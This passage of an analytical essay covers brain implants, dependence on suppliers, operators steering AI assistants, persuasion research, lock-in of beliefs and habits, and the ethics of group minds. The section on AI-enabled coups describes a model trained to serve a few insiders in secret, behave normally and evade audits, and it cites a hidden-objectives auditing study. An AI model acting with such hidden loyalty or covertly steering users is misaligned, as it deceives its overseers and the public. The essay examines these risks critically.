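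Devices that detect a mental state and respond to it already exist for people. *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos et al., 2021) describes one fitted to a woman whose severe depression had resisted other treatments. When the device detected a pattern of brain activity that accompanied her symptoms, it briefly stimulated another part of her brain, and her depression lifted. The treatment depended heavily on her help, because the researchers spent several days finding the right pattern and place to stimulate while she told them how she felt. But it also confirms part of Rafferty's argument, because the device changed her mood automatically, without her having to ask each time.

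A device that punished an opinion would first have to recognise it, so the limits on reading also apply here. If the device checked once a minute during 16 waking hours and gave a false alarm 1 per cent of the time, a completely loyal person would receive about ten undeserved shocks a day. People learn poorly from punishment that seems random, and some would probably find ways of thinking about politics that the software missed. Stimulation without surgery has much weaker effects, as the tiny rise in generosity in Hu and colleagues' experiment suggests.

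A regime would also have to protect its devices. Rafferty suggests that opponents could disable implants with cyberattacks or electromagnetic pulses, which destroy electronics. The pulses might free people from forced implants but could destroy nearby pacemakers and hospital equipment. Attackers could also use any software flaw that gave rescuers access to the implants.

### Depending on the supplier

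An operator can gain power over people by controlling something they cannot easily replace, even if it never reads or changes their thoughts. If switching to a rival's implant cost a user £60,000 in surgery and lost work, and the new implant lasted five years, the switch would cost £1,000 a month. The current supplier could therefore charge up to £1,000 a month more than its rival before the user would save money by leaving. It could instead impose conditions, such as access to the user's brain data. A chatbot user who can switch in an afternoon is much harder to exploit in this way.

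Users of Second Sight's retinal implants lost support when the company abandoned the technology. Its Argus II system sent images from a camera on a pair of glasses to electrodes on the retina, which gave blind people a crude form of vision. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (IEEE Spectrum, 2022) that more than 350 people had the company's implants. Second Sight stopped making the Argus II in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020, when it nearly went out of business. One Dutch user lost his artificial vision when the processor he wore on his belt broke. The company could not repair it, so he had to find a spare himself.

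Second Sight stopped supporting its users because it was failing, not because it wanted to control them, but a healthy company could deliberately threaten to withdraw support to make its users comply. Another company sometimes rescues a failed company's technology, though patients can't count on a buyer. Pixium Vision, the French company that developed the PRIMA implant, ran out of money, but Science Corporation bought the technology in 2024 and continued the work.

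When a chatbot company fails, its users' private chats may be among its most valuable assets. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* reported in October 2026 that Character.AI, which let people hold long conversations with artificial companions, had gone bankrupt. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to any sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*.

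A buyer won the platform in early December with a bid of just over $32 million, though the sale still needed a court's approval. The company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that the service would continue and that user data would go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. Adults who had confided in a companion could therefore find that a different company held the record of those conversations. Leaving the service would not by itself erase that record.

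Updates can also take away something that people rely on. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model some users had become very attached to, with GPT-5. After they complained, OpenAI quickly restored the old model for paying subscribers, but it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The complaints delayed the withdrawal, probably because users could take their money to a competitor, but users could not keep a copy of the model.

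### Changing what an assistant tells millions of people

An operator can change an assistant's answers by retraining the model or by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions that users normally do not see. Editing the prompt takes minutes and can affect every conversation that follows.

For example, in May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised tighter checks on such changes and published Grok's prompts, but did not name the person responsible.

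The change was so clumsy that users noticed it almost immediately, and it probably persuaded very few of them. A skilful operator would alter only the answers to relevant questions, perhaps by choosing which true facts to mention first. Known cases are therefore likely to be the crudest, and they give little idea of how often operators steer users without being noticed.

Persuasion experiments give a better idea of what quiet steering might achieve. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and choosing the right instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added very little. An operator controls both the training and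 the instructions, so it would not need to know much about a user to change their mind. In the tests that followed people up, more than a third of a conversation's effect remained a month later.

The most persuasive models also tended to make more false claims, because they persuaded people mainly by presenting many facts, some of which were wrong. Journalists and rival companies can check these claims. A model could avoid detection by sticking to the truth, but it might then persuade fewer people.

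Effects in a real election campaign were smaller but still considerable. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), Americans talked to a model about the 2024 presidential candidates. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the estimated effect of political advertisements in earlier elections. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

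People in those experiments talked to a model that was openly making a case. An assistant might have more opportunities to persuade people while helping them with something else. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues describe two experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, in which they gave people a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side of a social issue. The participants' own views moved towards the side it favoured, and most did not notice the bias. Warning them about it did not help.

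Even a small effect could decide a close vote. Suppose, using invented rates, that a tenth of voters ask one assistant about the candidates, and its answers lead 3 per cent of those to switch from one candidate to the other. Only 0.3 per cent of all votes would change, but the gap between the candidates would shift by 0.6 percentage points, because each switch takes a vote from one and gives it to the other. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by less than half of that. Real voters also hear from friends, opponents and the news, which would weaken the effect. Paid study participants who finish a conversation may also be more attentive than somebody checking a candidate's name on the way to vote.

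### AI that is secretly loyal to a few people

AI agents can act for themselves, while an assistant that only talks needs a person to act on what it says. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this ability to act could let a very small group seize a country. In the past, people who tried to take power needed the help of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems did the same work, a leader would no longer need their agreement.

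Davidson and his co-authors describe three dangers. A head of state could openly build military and government AI that obeyed him personally instead of the law. A company or government could keep the most powerful AI to itself and use it to plan a takeover, design weapons or break into computer systems. A few insiders at an AI company could train a model to secretly serve them while behaving normally for everyone else.

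A model with a secret loyalty could pass it on to its successors if it helped to build them, even if most of the company's engineers knew nothing about it. Ministries, banks and armies might then adopt these successors after ordinary tests found nothing wrong. Buying from several contractors would offer little protection if they had all built their products on the same model. The systems could wait until they controlled enough weapons and infrastructure to act together.

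The plan would require people to trust AI with far more force than they do now, and the insiders would have to deceive colleagues whose job was to examine the model. Those colleagues would have a reasonable chance of finding a hidden aim if they had full access. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only use the model as an ordinary customer would, without examining its internal workings or training data.

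A government that bought AI as a service would be in much the same position as the fourth team. The insiders could also choose who inspected the model, and might design its loyalty to evade the inspectors' methods, so three successes out of four may be too optimistic. But the teams had limited time, and real companies could keep looking for months.

A secretly loyal AI poses a different danger from one that pursues its own aims. It would do exactly what its makers wanted, so better methods of making AI obey could make a coup easier. Whether they did would depend on who gave the orders and who could check them.

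### Could reach, rivals or wide access prevent this?

One reason for optimism is that Rafferty's worst outcomes require cheap, precise, two-way brain implants in almost everyone, and implants may never reach most people. A dictator might instead implant only those able to overthrow him, such as generals and bodyguards. But these are also the people best placed to refuse, and demanding that they accept implants might provoke a coup.

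For now, steering users is the most important channel of control. Neuralink has implanted a few dozen people, whereas ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025. Many of them already type their worries, plans and political questions into it, so the operator can often learn what they think without decoding any brain activity. Dependence on the supplier comes second. Few people would suffer much if they lost a chatbot, but companies that run their work through one assistant could find it very expensive to leave.

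Competition between suppliers limits this power to some extent, because users can compare answers and might leave an assistant that became known for slanting them. But competition works less well against a slant that most users do not notice than against a price rise, which every customer can see. It is also less effective against a government that puts the same pressure on every supplier. Rivals may depend on one source of chips or computing, which would give its owner the kind of chokepoint that Mohseni describes.

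Wide access to capable assistants could spread power. A small opposition party with one could analyse a budget or answer official propaganda as quickly as a ministry. This is a modest version of Musk's hope that many Supermen would restrain one. Running a downloaded model at home also helps, though the copy would keep any bias or hidden loyalty from its training.

People can have access to AI without controlling it. If a government and its critics both rent the same assistant, the operator can improve it for one and secretly weaken it for the other. Even with equal treatment, a critic who can afford to run one copy of a model would be competing with a government that could run a million.

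## Could such control become permanent?

Brain implants alone probably could not make control permanent, because somebody would still have to run them, and that person could die, lose power or decide to stop. Control could last much longer if AI enforced fixed goals without human help. A population could also get stuck with a false belief or a bad habit that no ruler chose.

### How past tyrannies ended

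Totalitarian regimes try to control nearly every part of life, and the best-known ones did not last long. The economist Bryan Caplan asked why in a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and Econlib (2005) published extracts in advance. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and its Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives.

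Caplan concluded that a totalitarian state can last only if it solves the problem of succession. Future leaders may lose faith in the system if they see that people elsewhere live better. The state could shield them from foreign influence, but it would then fall behind its rivals. He argued on Econlib (2010) that the Soviet Union fell because "half-hearted Communists" such as Mikhail Gorbachev were unwilling to kill enough people to keep power. That explanation probably puts too much weight on one generation's character, since the Soviet economy was also failing and several republics wanted to leave.

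A period of looser political control may not last. In Democracy Paradox's *Minxin Pei Warns China Has Descended into Totalitarianism* (2026), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that China is now closer to totalitarianism than to authoritarianism, although real political reform seemed possible there in the 1980s.

Revolts have ended dictatorships too. Rafferty cites Romania, where a popular uprising brought down the communist regime in 1989. But the army changed sides within a week of the first protests, and the uprising might well have failed if the army had stayed loyal.

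### What integration could remove

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers a world where AI can do every job at least as well and as cheaply as any person. A ruler in that world, like the leader of an AI-enabled coup, would not need human soldiers or officials who might defect, so a revolt would have to defeat the machines by force.

AI could also solve the succession problem, because software doesn't age and its owners can copy it. The three authors point out that nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a new technology. An institution that stored its founders' values in an AI mind could start up that mind and ask it whenever a new question arose.

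Extra copies would protect those values from accidental damage. If each copy of a rule has a 1 per cent chance of developing an error before the next check, and the system follows the majority, the chance that at least two of three copies fail is about 0.03 per cent. With five copies, the chance that at least three fail is about 0.001 per cent. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would need to keep them far apart.

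An AI has to keep learning, and what it learns might change its goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest restarting the original version of the AI for important decisions, explaining the situation to several copies in different ways, and comparing their answers. To guard against any remaining risk of change, an institution could forbid philosophical inquiry or stop technological progress altogether. That might keep its values fixed, but it would do enormous harm to everyone living under it.

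Outside pressure would remain unless the institution dominated the world. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but its government wanted them again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The Forethought paper concludes that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an AI-run institution and let it defend itself, the institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. The paper does not predict that anybody will do this. It would also require people to learn how to give AI the goals they intend, which they cannot yet do reliably.

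Ending old age might matter less than Caplan's argument suggests. The same paper mentions an analysis in which the researcher Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, presumably because most lose power before they would die of old age. The gain could be much larger for a dictator who had already dealt with coups and revolts.

Brain implants would do less than AI to solve the succession problem. If implants made everyone loyal to whoever held the controls, a rival who seized them would win the population's loyalty at once. People would still obey, but their new ruler might have quite different aims, or might set them free. A dictator could implant his heir, or even himself, to prevent this. But somebody else would then have to adjust and repair the device, and that person would have power over the dictator.

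### Can free states fall and never recover?

Rafferty argues that permanent control would not need a world government. Implants would protect a regime from its own people, and nuclear weapons would protect it from invasion. Free countries would still sometimes become dictatorships, as they do now, but dictatorships would never become free again. He concludes that every country would eventually be a dictatorship, even if each one fell for its own reasons.

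He gives no rates, but invented ones show how the argument works. Suppose every country starts free, and in each century a free country has a 10 per cent chance of falling and a fallen one has a probability *r* of recovering. The share of free countries settles at *r* / (*r* + 0.1), where falls and recoveries balance.

| Countries still free | 30% recover per century | 1% recover per century | None recover |
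|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 century | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| After 5 centuries | 77% | 60% | 59% |
| After 20 centuries | 75% | 18% | 12% |
| In the long run | 75% | 9% | 0% |

If no country ever recovers, half of them will be under such control after about 6.6 centuries. A recovery rate of 1 per cent gives almost the same result for the first five centuries, so people living then could hardly tell whether the control was permanent or just very durable.

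The outcome depends as much on how often free states become dictatorships as on how often dictatorships become free. Free states could use some of the same technology to protect themselves, for example by building military AI that refuses unconstitutional orders and letting several independent bodies inspect it. If this cut their chance of becoming dictatorships to 0.1 per cent a century, 91 per cent of countries would be free in the long run, even if only 1 per cent of dictatorships became free each century. Rafferty's conclusion holds only if new technology makes dictatorships far more stable without doing the same for free states.

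Nuclear weapons also protect a regime less than Rafferty suggests. They deter invasion, but they would not stop other countries from refusing to sell the regime chips, attacking its software or growing much richer than it. Rafferty accepts that totalitarian states tend to stagnate. A state whose officials could not have a critical thought might stagnate even faster, because nobody would report that a policy was failing. Still, a regime can survive a long decline if nobody inside the country can object.

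### How likely is a permanent world dictatorship?

Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years, and last for at least another thousand, at 5 per cent. He admitted on Econlib (2008) that this involved guesswork. In 2020 Rafferty estimated the risk from brain-computer interfaces over the next hundred years by multiplying five probabilities:

- 70 per cent that someone develops sufficiently powerful interfaces and they become popular
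- 30 per cent that at least one government then uses them to control a large part of its population
- 5 per cent that regimes of this kind come to dominate the world
- 90 per cent that their control reaches practically everyone
- 90 per cent that it lasts as long as humanity does

The product is about 0.9 per cent. Rafferty also tried less cautious figures of 85, 70, 10, 95 and 95 per cent, which give 5.4 per cent. Most of the difference comes from the chances of government use and global spread.

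The probability of global spread is the smallest of the estimates and one of the hardest to justify. Rafferty thought the most likely route was for countries to fall separately. Suppose three great powers are free and would all have to fall. For the chance of all three falling to reach 5 per cent, each would need a 37 per cent chance of falling within the century, which seems high. The estimate is easier to defend if the falls are connected. Rafferty also considered a dominant country that spread its implants to states that depended on its economy, and later misused the implants.

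The 90 per cent chance of lasting barely lowers the total, but it may be far too high. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each century would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, but only a 37 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, its risk of collapse would have to be about one in 95,000 per century. Loyal subjects would not be enough to keep the risk that low, since wars between regimes, natural disasters and faulty updates could also end a regime. If the chance of lasting were 10 per cent instead of 90, the total would fall to about 0.09 per cent.

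The 70 per cent chance of development also looks less credible now. Rafferty reasoned that mind-controlling interfaces would be easier to build than AI that matches people across most mental work, but AI has since advanced much faster than implants. If AI that capable comes first, a tyrant could rely on AI soldiers and officials and might never need to implant anyone. The estimate leaves out this route to lasting control, which now looks more plausible. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the wider danger, judges such outcomes not particularly likely but does not dismiss them.

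### Getting stuck without a tyrant

A population could also lock in its own opinions by accident. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people who all consult one AI adviser, which also learns from them. Each person gathers evidence about an unknown quantity and hears the AI's estimate of it. They treat the AI as an independent source, but its estimate already includes their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their strengthened opinions and repeats them with even more confidence.

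Let *N* be the number of agents, counting the AI. Let *λ*₁ be the AI's trust in each person and *λ*₂ each person's trust in the AI, where 0 means ignoring the other's belief and 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. Passing the AI's confidence to the *N* − 1 people and back multiplies it by (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂. If this factor is below 1, the repeated confidence fades and new evidence eventually corrects any mistake. If it is above 1, old confidence grows exponentially while new evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, so the group becomes certain of roughly what it believed at the start.

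With 100 people and one AI, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If trust were 0.2 each way, each round trip would multiply confidence by four, and five would multiply it by about a thousand.

Qiu and colleagues prove that above this threshold the group always settles on a false belief, but they count any belief that isn't exactly right as false. If 100 people make independent measurements that are typically off by 10, their first average will typically be off by only about 1, so the group might be stuck with an error that hardly matters. The danger is greater if everyone starts with the same bias, or if an operator shifts the AI's early answers, because the loop would preserve those errors too.

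Qiu and colleagues warn against reading the formula to mean that a million users would need trust of only 0.001 each way for lock-in, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the AI does the same, so that its trust in all its users adds up to 1, lock-in requires *λ*₂ to exceed 1, meaning that people trust the AI's judgement more than their own. Many users may already do so on subjects they know little about. An AI that could check facts for itself would weaken the loop by bringing in evidence that did not come from its users.

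Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum. In every round, the simulated people consulted an authority, played by the same model, which had read all their opinions. On each topic, the group converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. Opinions on whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier were divided at first, averaging about 0.5, but ended clustered around 0.9. The convergence may partly reflect the model's own tendencies, because it played everyone. The researchers also told the participants how far to trust the authority, and the participants received no new evidence.

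Their evidence from real conversations is mixed. They analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT's models through another website over about a year, and measured the variety of ideas in people's messages. On morality, politics and religion, variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The main measure turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, as it would if models trained on recent users were narrowing people's ideas. Other measures gave conflicting results for one of those dates. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. Messages are also an imperfect guide to belief, since people may use a new version for different tasks.

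People can get stuck with a bad habit even if they all recognise that it is bad. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, analyses the choice between checking an AI's work and accepting it unchecked, which has the same structure as the fishing game. Each worker gains by not checking, whatever the others do, so everyone stops checking and all end up worse off than if they had all checked.

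Hila calls the result delegation lock-in. Careful workers also delegate because they would otherwise fall behind. Undetected errors then spread, and people lose the skills to find them, so delegation gets harder to reverse the longer it lasts. The idea extends the economist Brian Arthur's account of how an inferior technology can win because so many people already use it. Hila adds that the quality of the results may fall once too many people delegate.

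Two better outcomes are possible in Hila's account. A minority may keep checking because they care about accuracy or want to understand the answer, which stops the whole population from drifting into delegation. Or institutions may change the payoffs by auditing people's work and requiring them to disclose their use of AI. With the fishing game's payoffs, an employer who caught one unchecked report in five would need to set a penalty of more than 10 points to make checking worthwhile.

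Hila has no data or simulation to support the assumed payoffs, and they may not hold for long. If an AI makes fewer mistakes than the people checking it, everyone might gain accuracy by delegating to it. But they would also become less able to notice if the operator changed the AI's goals.

### When a lasting commitment is good

Some things may be worth making very hard to undo. The Forethought paper mentions basic human rights and a ban on weapons of mass destruction. It also argues that some stability may be necessary to stop anyone from locking in bad values later. Rivals who cannot rely on each other's promises might jointly design an AI to enforce their treaty.

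An enforcer that strong is dangerous if the wrong people capture it. Caplan thought the great political danger was movement towards world government, under which officials would have no freer country to compare with their own. *Stable totalitarianism* warns that totalitarians could take over institutions created to monitor dangerous technology. A treaty would carry less of this risk if its enforcer could inspect laboratories for biological weapons but had no power over courts, elections or the press.

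Whether a commitment is good depends partly on whom it restrains and who can still change it. Germany's parliament cannot amend the constitution to remove its protection of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy, but the German people may replace the whole constitution. This restrains those in power and leaves the public a way to change the rules. A permanent state religion would instead restrain the public and leave them no way to change it.

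People can be badly wrong about what deserves protection, as many past societies were about slavery, so it makes sense to lock in very few things, and at first only for a limited time. The Forethought paper notes that an institution could become more stable gradually, as its founders grew more confident of their values. A gradual approach gives the founders time to notice mistakes, but there may be no clear moment when outsiders can see that change has become impossible.

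Merging human minds with machines makes a commitment harder to judge, because it can change the people whose approval would normally count in the commitment's favour. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists the ability to make lasting changes to oneself among the developments that could make early choices persist. Suppose a woman joins a political movement at 20 and has an implant make her devotion permanent. At 50 she has no regrets, but because of the implant she would have none even if she had chosen badly. Similarly, if an AI adviser shapes what a population thinks, the population's support for the adviser's rules is weak evidence that the rules are good. Better evidence would come from people who had never used the adviser, or who had stopped using it for long enough to form their own view.

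## Does a person still decide, and would a group mind be a loss?

Most people who use an AI assistant or a brain implant still decide for themselves, although a small share hand over judgements they later wish they had made alone. A group mind could take over far more of a person's decisions, because it might leave no separate person to object. Whether that would be a loss depends largely on whether members could still disagree with the group mind and leave it.

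### When a tool becomes part of the mind

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can include objects outside the body. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps the facts he needs in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, on 53rd Street, and goes there. Inga, who has a healthy memory, recalls the address instead. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same about Otto, because his notebook serves the same purpose as her memory.

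Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind, but they would not count a library book. Otto always carries the notebook, finds things in it easily and trusts what he reads without checking. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it, although Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this mattered. For many people, an AI assistant on a phone comes close to meeting the first three conditions, but it fails the fourth because they have not approved in advance what it will tell them.

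Otto's notebook also has no operator. If its manufacturer could rewrite the pages overnight and changed 53rd Street to 35th, Otto would walk to the wrong place and feel that he was following his own memory. He would miss the change because he trusts the notebook without checking, which is one of the reasons for counting it as part of his mind. If Clark and Chalmers are right, a company that retrains an assistant may be altering its users' minds without touching their brains. That would give users a stronger claim to a say in updates than customers usually have.

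Critics such as the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reply that a tool can affect someone's thinking without being part of it. But Otto ends up in the wrong street whichever view is right. He could protect himself by checking some addresses against a map, though he would then be treating the notebook less like his own memory and more like any other source.

### What implant patients report

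For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2019), the philosopher Frederic Gilbert and his colleagues interviewed six people with epilepsy about how an implant that predicted seizures had affected them. The implant recorded their brain activity, and a hand-held unit showed them when a seizure was likely. Some felt more in control and more like themselves, while others felt distressed, out of control and cut off from the person they had been. The implant never stimulated anyone's brain, so even a device that only reads brain activity can change how people see themselves.

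In 2023 Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook described a woman from the same trial who came to feel that she and the device were one. Its warnings gave her time to take medication, and she became much more confident. Then NeuroVista, the company behind the implant, ran out of money. Surgeons removed the device although she wanted to keep it, and she felt that she had lost part of herself. Her reaction is what we would expect if Clark and Chalmers are right. Her case also suggests that a supplier can do serious harm by withdrawing a device that only gives advice.

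For *I Miss Being Me* (2017), Gilbert's team interviewed 17 people with Parkinson's disease who had received deep brain stimulation, a treatment that sends current through electrodes implanted in the brain. Some felt like strangers to themselves afterwards. Those who had felt more alienated by their illness before surgery tended to feel more estranged after it, so the device was probably not the only cause.

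These interviews show what can happen to people with implants, but the groups were too small to show how often it happens. Gilbert himself has warned against making too much of such cases. He and two colleagues later reviewed more than 1,500 articles on whether deep brain stimulation changes personality, identity or autonomy. They found very little first-hand evidence that it does, though ethicists often repeat the claim.

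### Handing judgement to an assistant

Far more people have an AI assistant than an implant. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that the person has false beliefs, makes value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or acts against their own values. Losing a skill doesn't by itself count as disempowerment, because a sailor who forgets how to steer by the stars can still go where she wants with satellite navigation. Deference doesn't by itself count either, since a patient may have good reason to trust a doctor.

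A conversation rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured risk. A Claude model rated each relevant conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe. For value judgements, "severe" meant the user systematically left moral questions to the AI. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message the AI had written.

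| Type of harm | Conversations with severe risk | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| **False beliefs** | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| **Value judgements that aren't the user's own** | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| **Actions against the user's values** | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

The last column also includes conversations where the risk was only moderate. At these rates, if a service had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would carry a severe risk of false beliefs and 18,000 would show signs that users had acted against their values.

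The risk was concentrated in personal matters. It was moderate or severe in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. Some users asked what to write to a romantic interest across 50 or more exchanges. Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before sending, so the messages presumably reflected Claude more than the sender.

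These rates are reassuringly low, but the true ones are probably higher. Someone who regrets taking an AI's advice may never go back to say so, and a single conversation cannot show whether a user has become more dependent over a year. The first round of screening also missed about one in ten relevant conversations. The Claude model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is an undemanding standard on a four-level scale. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing unflattering results about its product.

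Users gave a thumbs-up to the riskier conversations more often than to conversations in general. These conversations also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, although Sharma and colleagues could not tell why. A company that trains its assistant to earn approval may be training it to take over users' decisions. Freedom to leave offers little protection, because users might be more likely to abandon an assistant that told them to think for themselves.

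Torres, who taught a class of 350 students, is more worried about lost skills. Torres thinks students who rely on AI for critical thinking have already partly merged with it, and might experience its sudden absence as reversible brain damage. When Torres asked the students to raise a hand if they knew of anyone in the class who had used a chatbot to write a whole assignment, two-thirds did. Cheating may have been rare, however. If each student knew the habits of 20 classmates, two-thirds could truthfully raise a hand even if only about 5 per cent had cheated. The worry about lost skills is still sound, because people need critical thinking to judge an assistant's answers, whereas a sailor can use satellite navigation without knowing how to steer by the stars.

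Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, argue that once AI becomes part of how someone thinks, external constraints alone can't make it safe, so the person and the AI need to regulate each other. The person should set the goals and make the value judgements, while the AI finds patterns and explores alternatives. The AI should also reveal its sources where possible, admit uncertainty and prompt the user to check when a lot is at stake.

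They are especially concerned about influence that comes before conscious thought. For example, an assistant that shortlists five of 50 flats for someone has shaped her choice before she starts choosing. They also distinguish how often people rely on an AI from whether people rely on it at the right times. Suppose an AI would make 50 of a person's 100 decisions better than she would. If she hands over 50 at random, only about 25 will be ones the AI makes better.

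Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework. The framework also treats the person and the AI as a pair, although most assistants have an operator too. A user could spend months teaching an assistant to challenge her, and then an update could make it agreeable again. Mutual regulation would therefore need to give users some influence over the operator as well as the assistant.

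### Who is responsible for a joint act?

Tim Urban imagined a mentor taking over a novice surgeon's hands through a brain link. If the patient died, most people would probably blame the mentor, even though the novice had accepted the connection. It would be much less clear whom to blame if five mentors had each contributed part of every movement.

In *Merging Minds*, Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023) argue that the leading theories of joint action do not fit such cases. According to the philosopher Michael Bratman, two people act together when each intends that they do so, their plans fit together, and both know all this. The three monkeys that moved a virtual arm at Duke University met none of these conditions, because they didn't know about each other. Yet Lyreskog and colleagues think the monkeys solved the task as a group. People in a large brain network might similarly reach a decision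 that none of them remembers making.

The network might also give its members new desires without anyone knowing where they came from. Suppose the members of a council link their brains and all come to favour closing a hospital. One member may have wanted this from the start, the software may have amplified a faint preference, or the operator may have added the idea. In each case, the members could sincerely say they had changed their minds.

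People cannot trace most of their ordinary desires either. Someone who longs to live by the sea may not know whether the wish came from childhood holidays or from advertising. But advertisers have to work through what people see and hear, whereas a direct link might bypass the senses. A link could also keep a record, though. Zohny and Savulescu, in *When Two Become One*, suggest that the law could require makers of brain-link software to show users exactly how it was being used. Manipulation might then be easier to prove than in an ordinary abusive relationship, provided nobody could tamper with the record.

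Lyreskog and colleagues tentatively propose holding members responsible for what a joined mind does if they intended the result or could foresee it. They also suggest that if members can separate again, others may hold them accountable as individuals who acted in a group, but if they can't, there is little choice but to treat the whole as one individual. This would at least prevent people from escaping blame for a crime by merging to commit it and then separating.

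Under the foresight rule, if a network's plans were hidden from its members, none of them would be to blame for what it did. But someone still has to build and run the network, so the less its members can see, the more responsibility its operator should bear.

### The case for a hivemind

*In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, by the philosophers Danaher and Petersen, argues that joining minds could be good for people. They describe two kinds of unity. A group has rational unity to the extent that its members share beliefs, goals and plans, as a close couple or a well-run company partly does. It has phenomenological unity to the extent that its members share experiences, such as seeing or feeling the same thing. In the extreme case, which Danaher and Petersen choose to defend, the members dissolve into the whole and no longer have moral value of their own.

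They first argue for keeping an open mind. A white man in eighteenth-century Europe would probably have endorsed slavery and opposed equal rights for women. Since moral views have changed so much, today's may be wrong too, including the view that individuals matter most. They add that this view is fairly recent and mostly Western. Ancient Greek societies gave priority to the family and the state, and many Buddhists deny that anyone has a lasting self.

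This argument is a good reason to listen to the case for a hivemind, but it gives little support to the hivemind itself. Most of the moral changes Danaher and Petersen mention gave more protection to individuals whom others had treated as less important than a nation, a household or an empire. The end of slavery gives little reason to think that people had cared too much about the individual. Danaher and Petersen call this argument a warm-up and rely on their second argument to show that a hivemind would be desirable.

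That argument appeals to four goods, starting with intimacy. Lovers and friends try to get past the barrier between their minds, and a direct link might remove it. Danaher and Petersen consider the objection that intimacy needs two people. They reply that a partial merger would leave two people, and that it is unclear why being separate should be essential to intimacy. The first reply is better, because if two lovers became one person, that person would have nobody to be close to.

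The second good is solving problems. Research increasingly needs large teams, and some papers have no author who understands the whole. Danaher and Petersen think a closely joined group could achieve more, and that finding a cure for cancer matters far more than who finds it. They are right about the cure, but a hivemind that merged everyone's beliefs would lose the independent judgements that often make groups more accurate.

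The third good that Danaher and Petersen describe is impartiality. People who see themselves as separate tend to favour themselves, and they cite Derek Parfit, who felt less imprisoned in himself after he stopped believing in a deep, separate self. Members of a hivemind would have no reason to favour themselves over one another. However, a hivemind that cared for its members would only be looking after itself, which is not generosity. It could also be selfish towards outsiders, like the two joined villages that overfished the lake.

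The last good is meaning, which many people find by contributing to something larger than themselves. Danaher and Petersen suggest that a member might share in the hivemind's much longer life, just as a company can outlive its founders. But the founders still die, so the comparison offers limited comfort.

### Three objections to the hivemind

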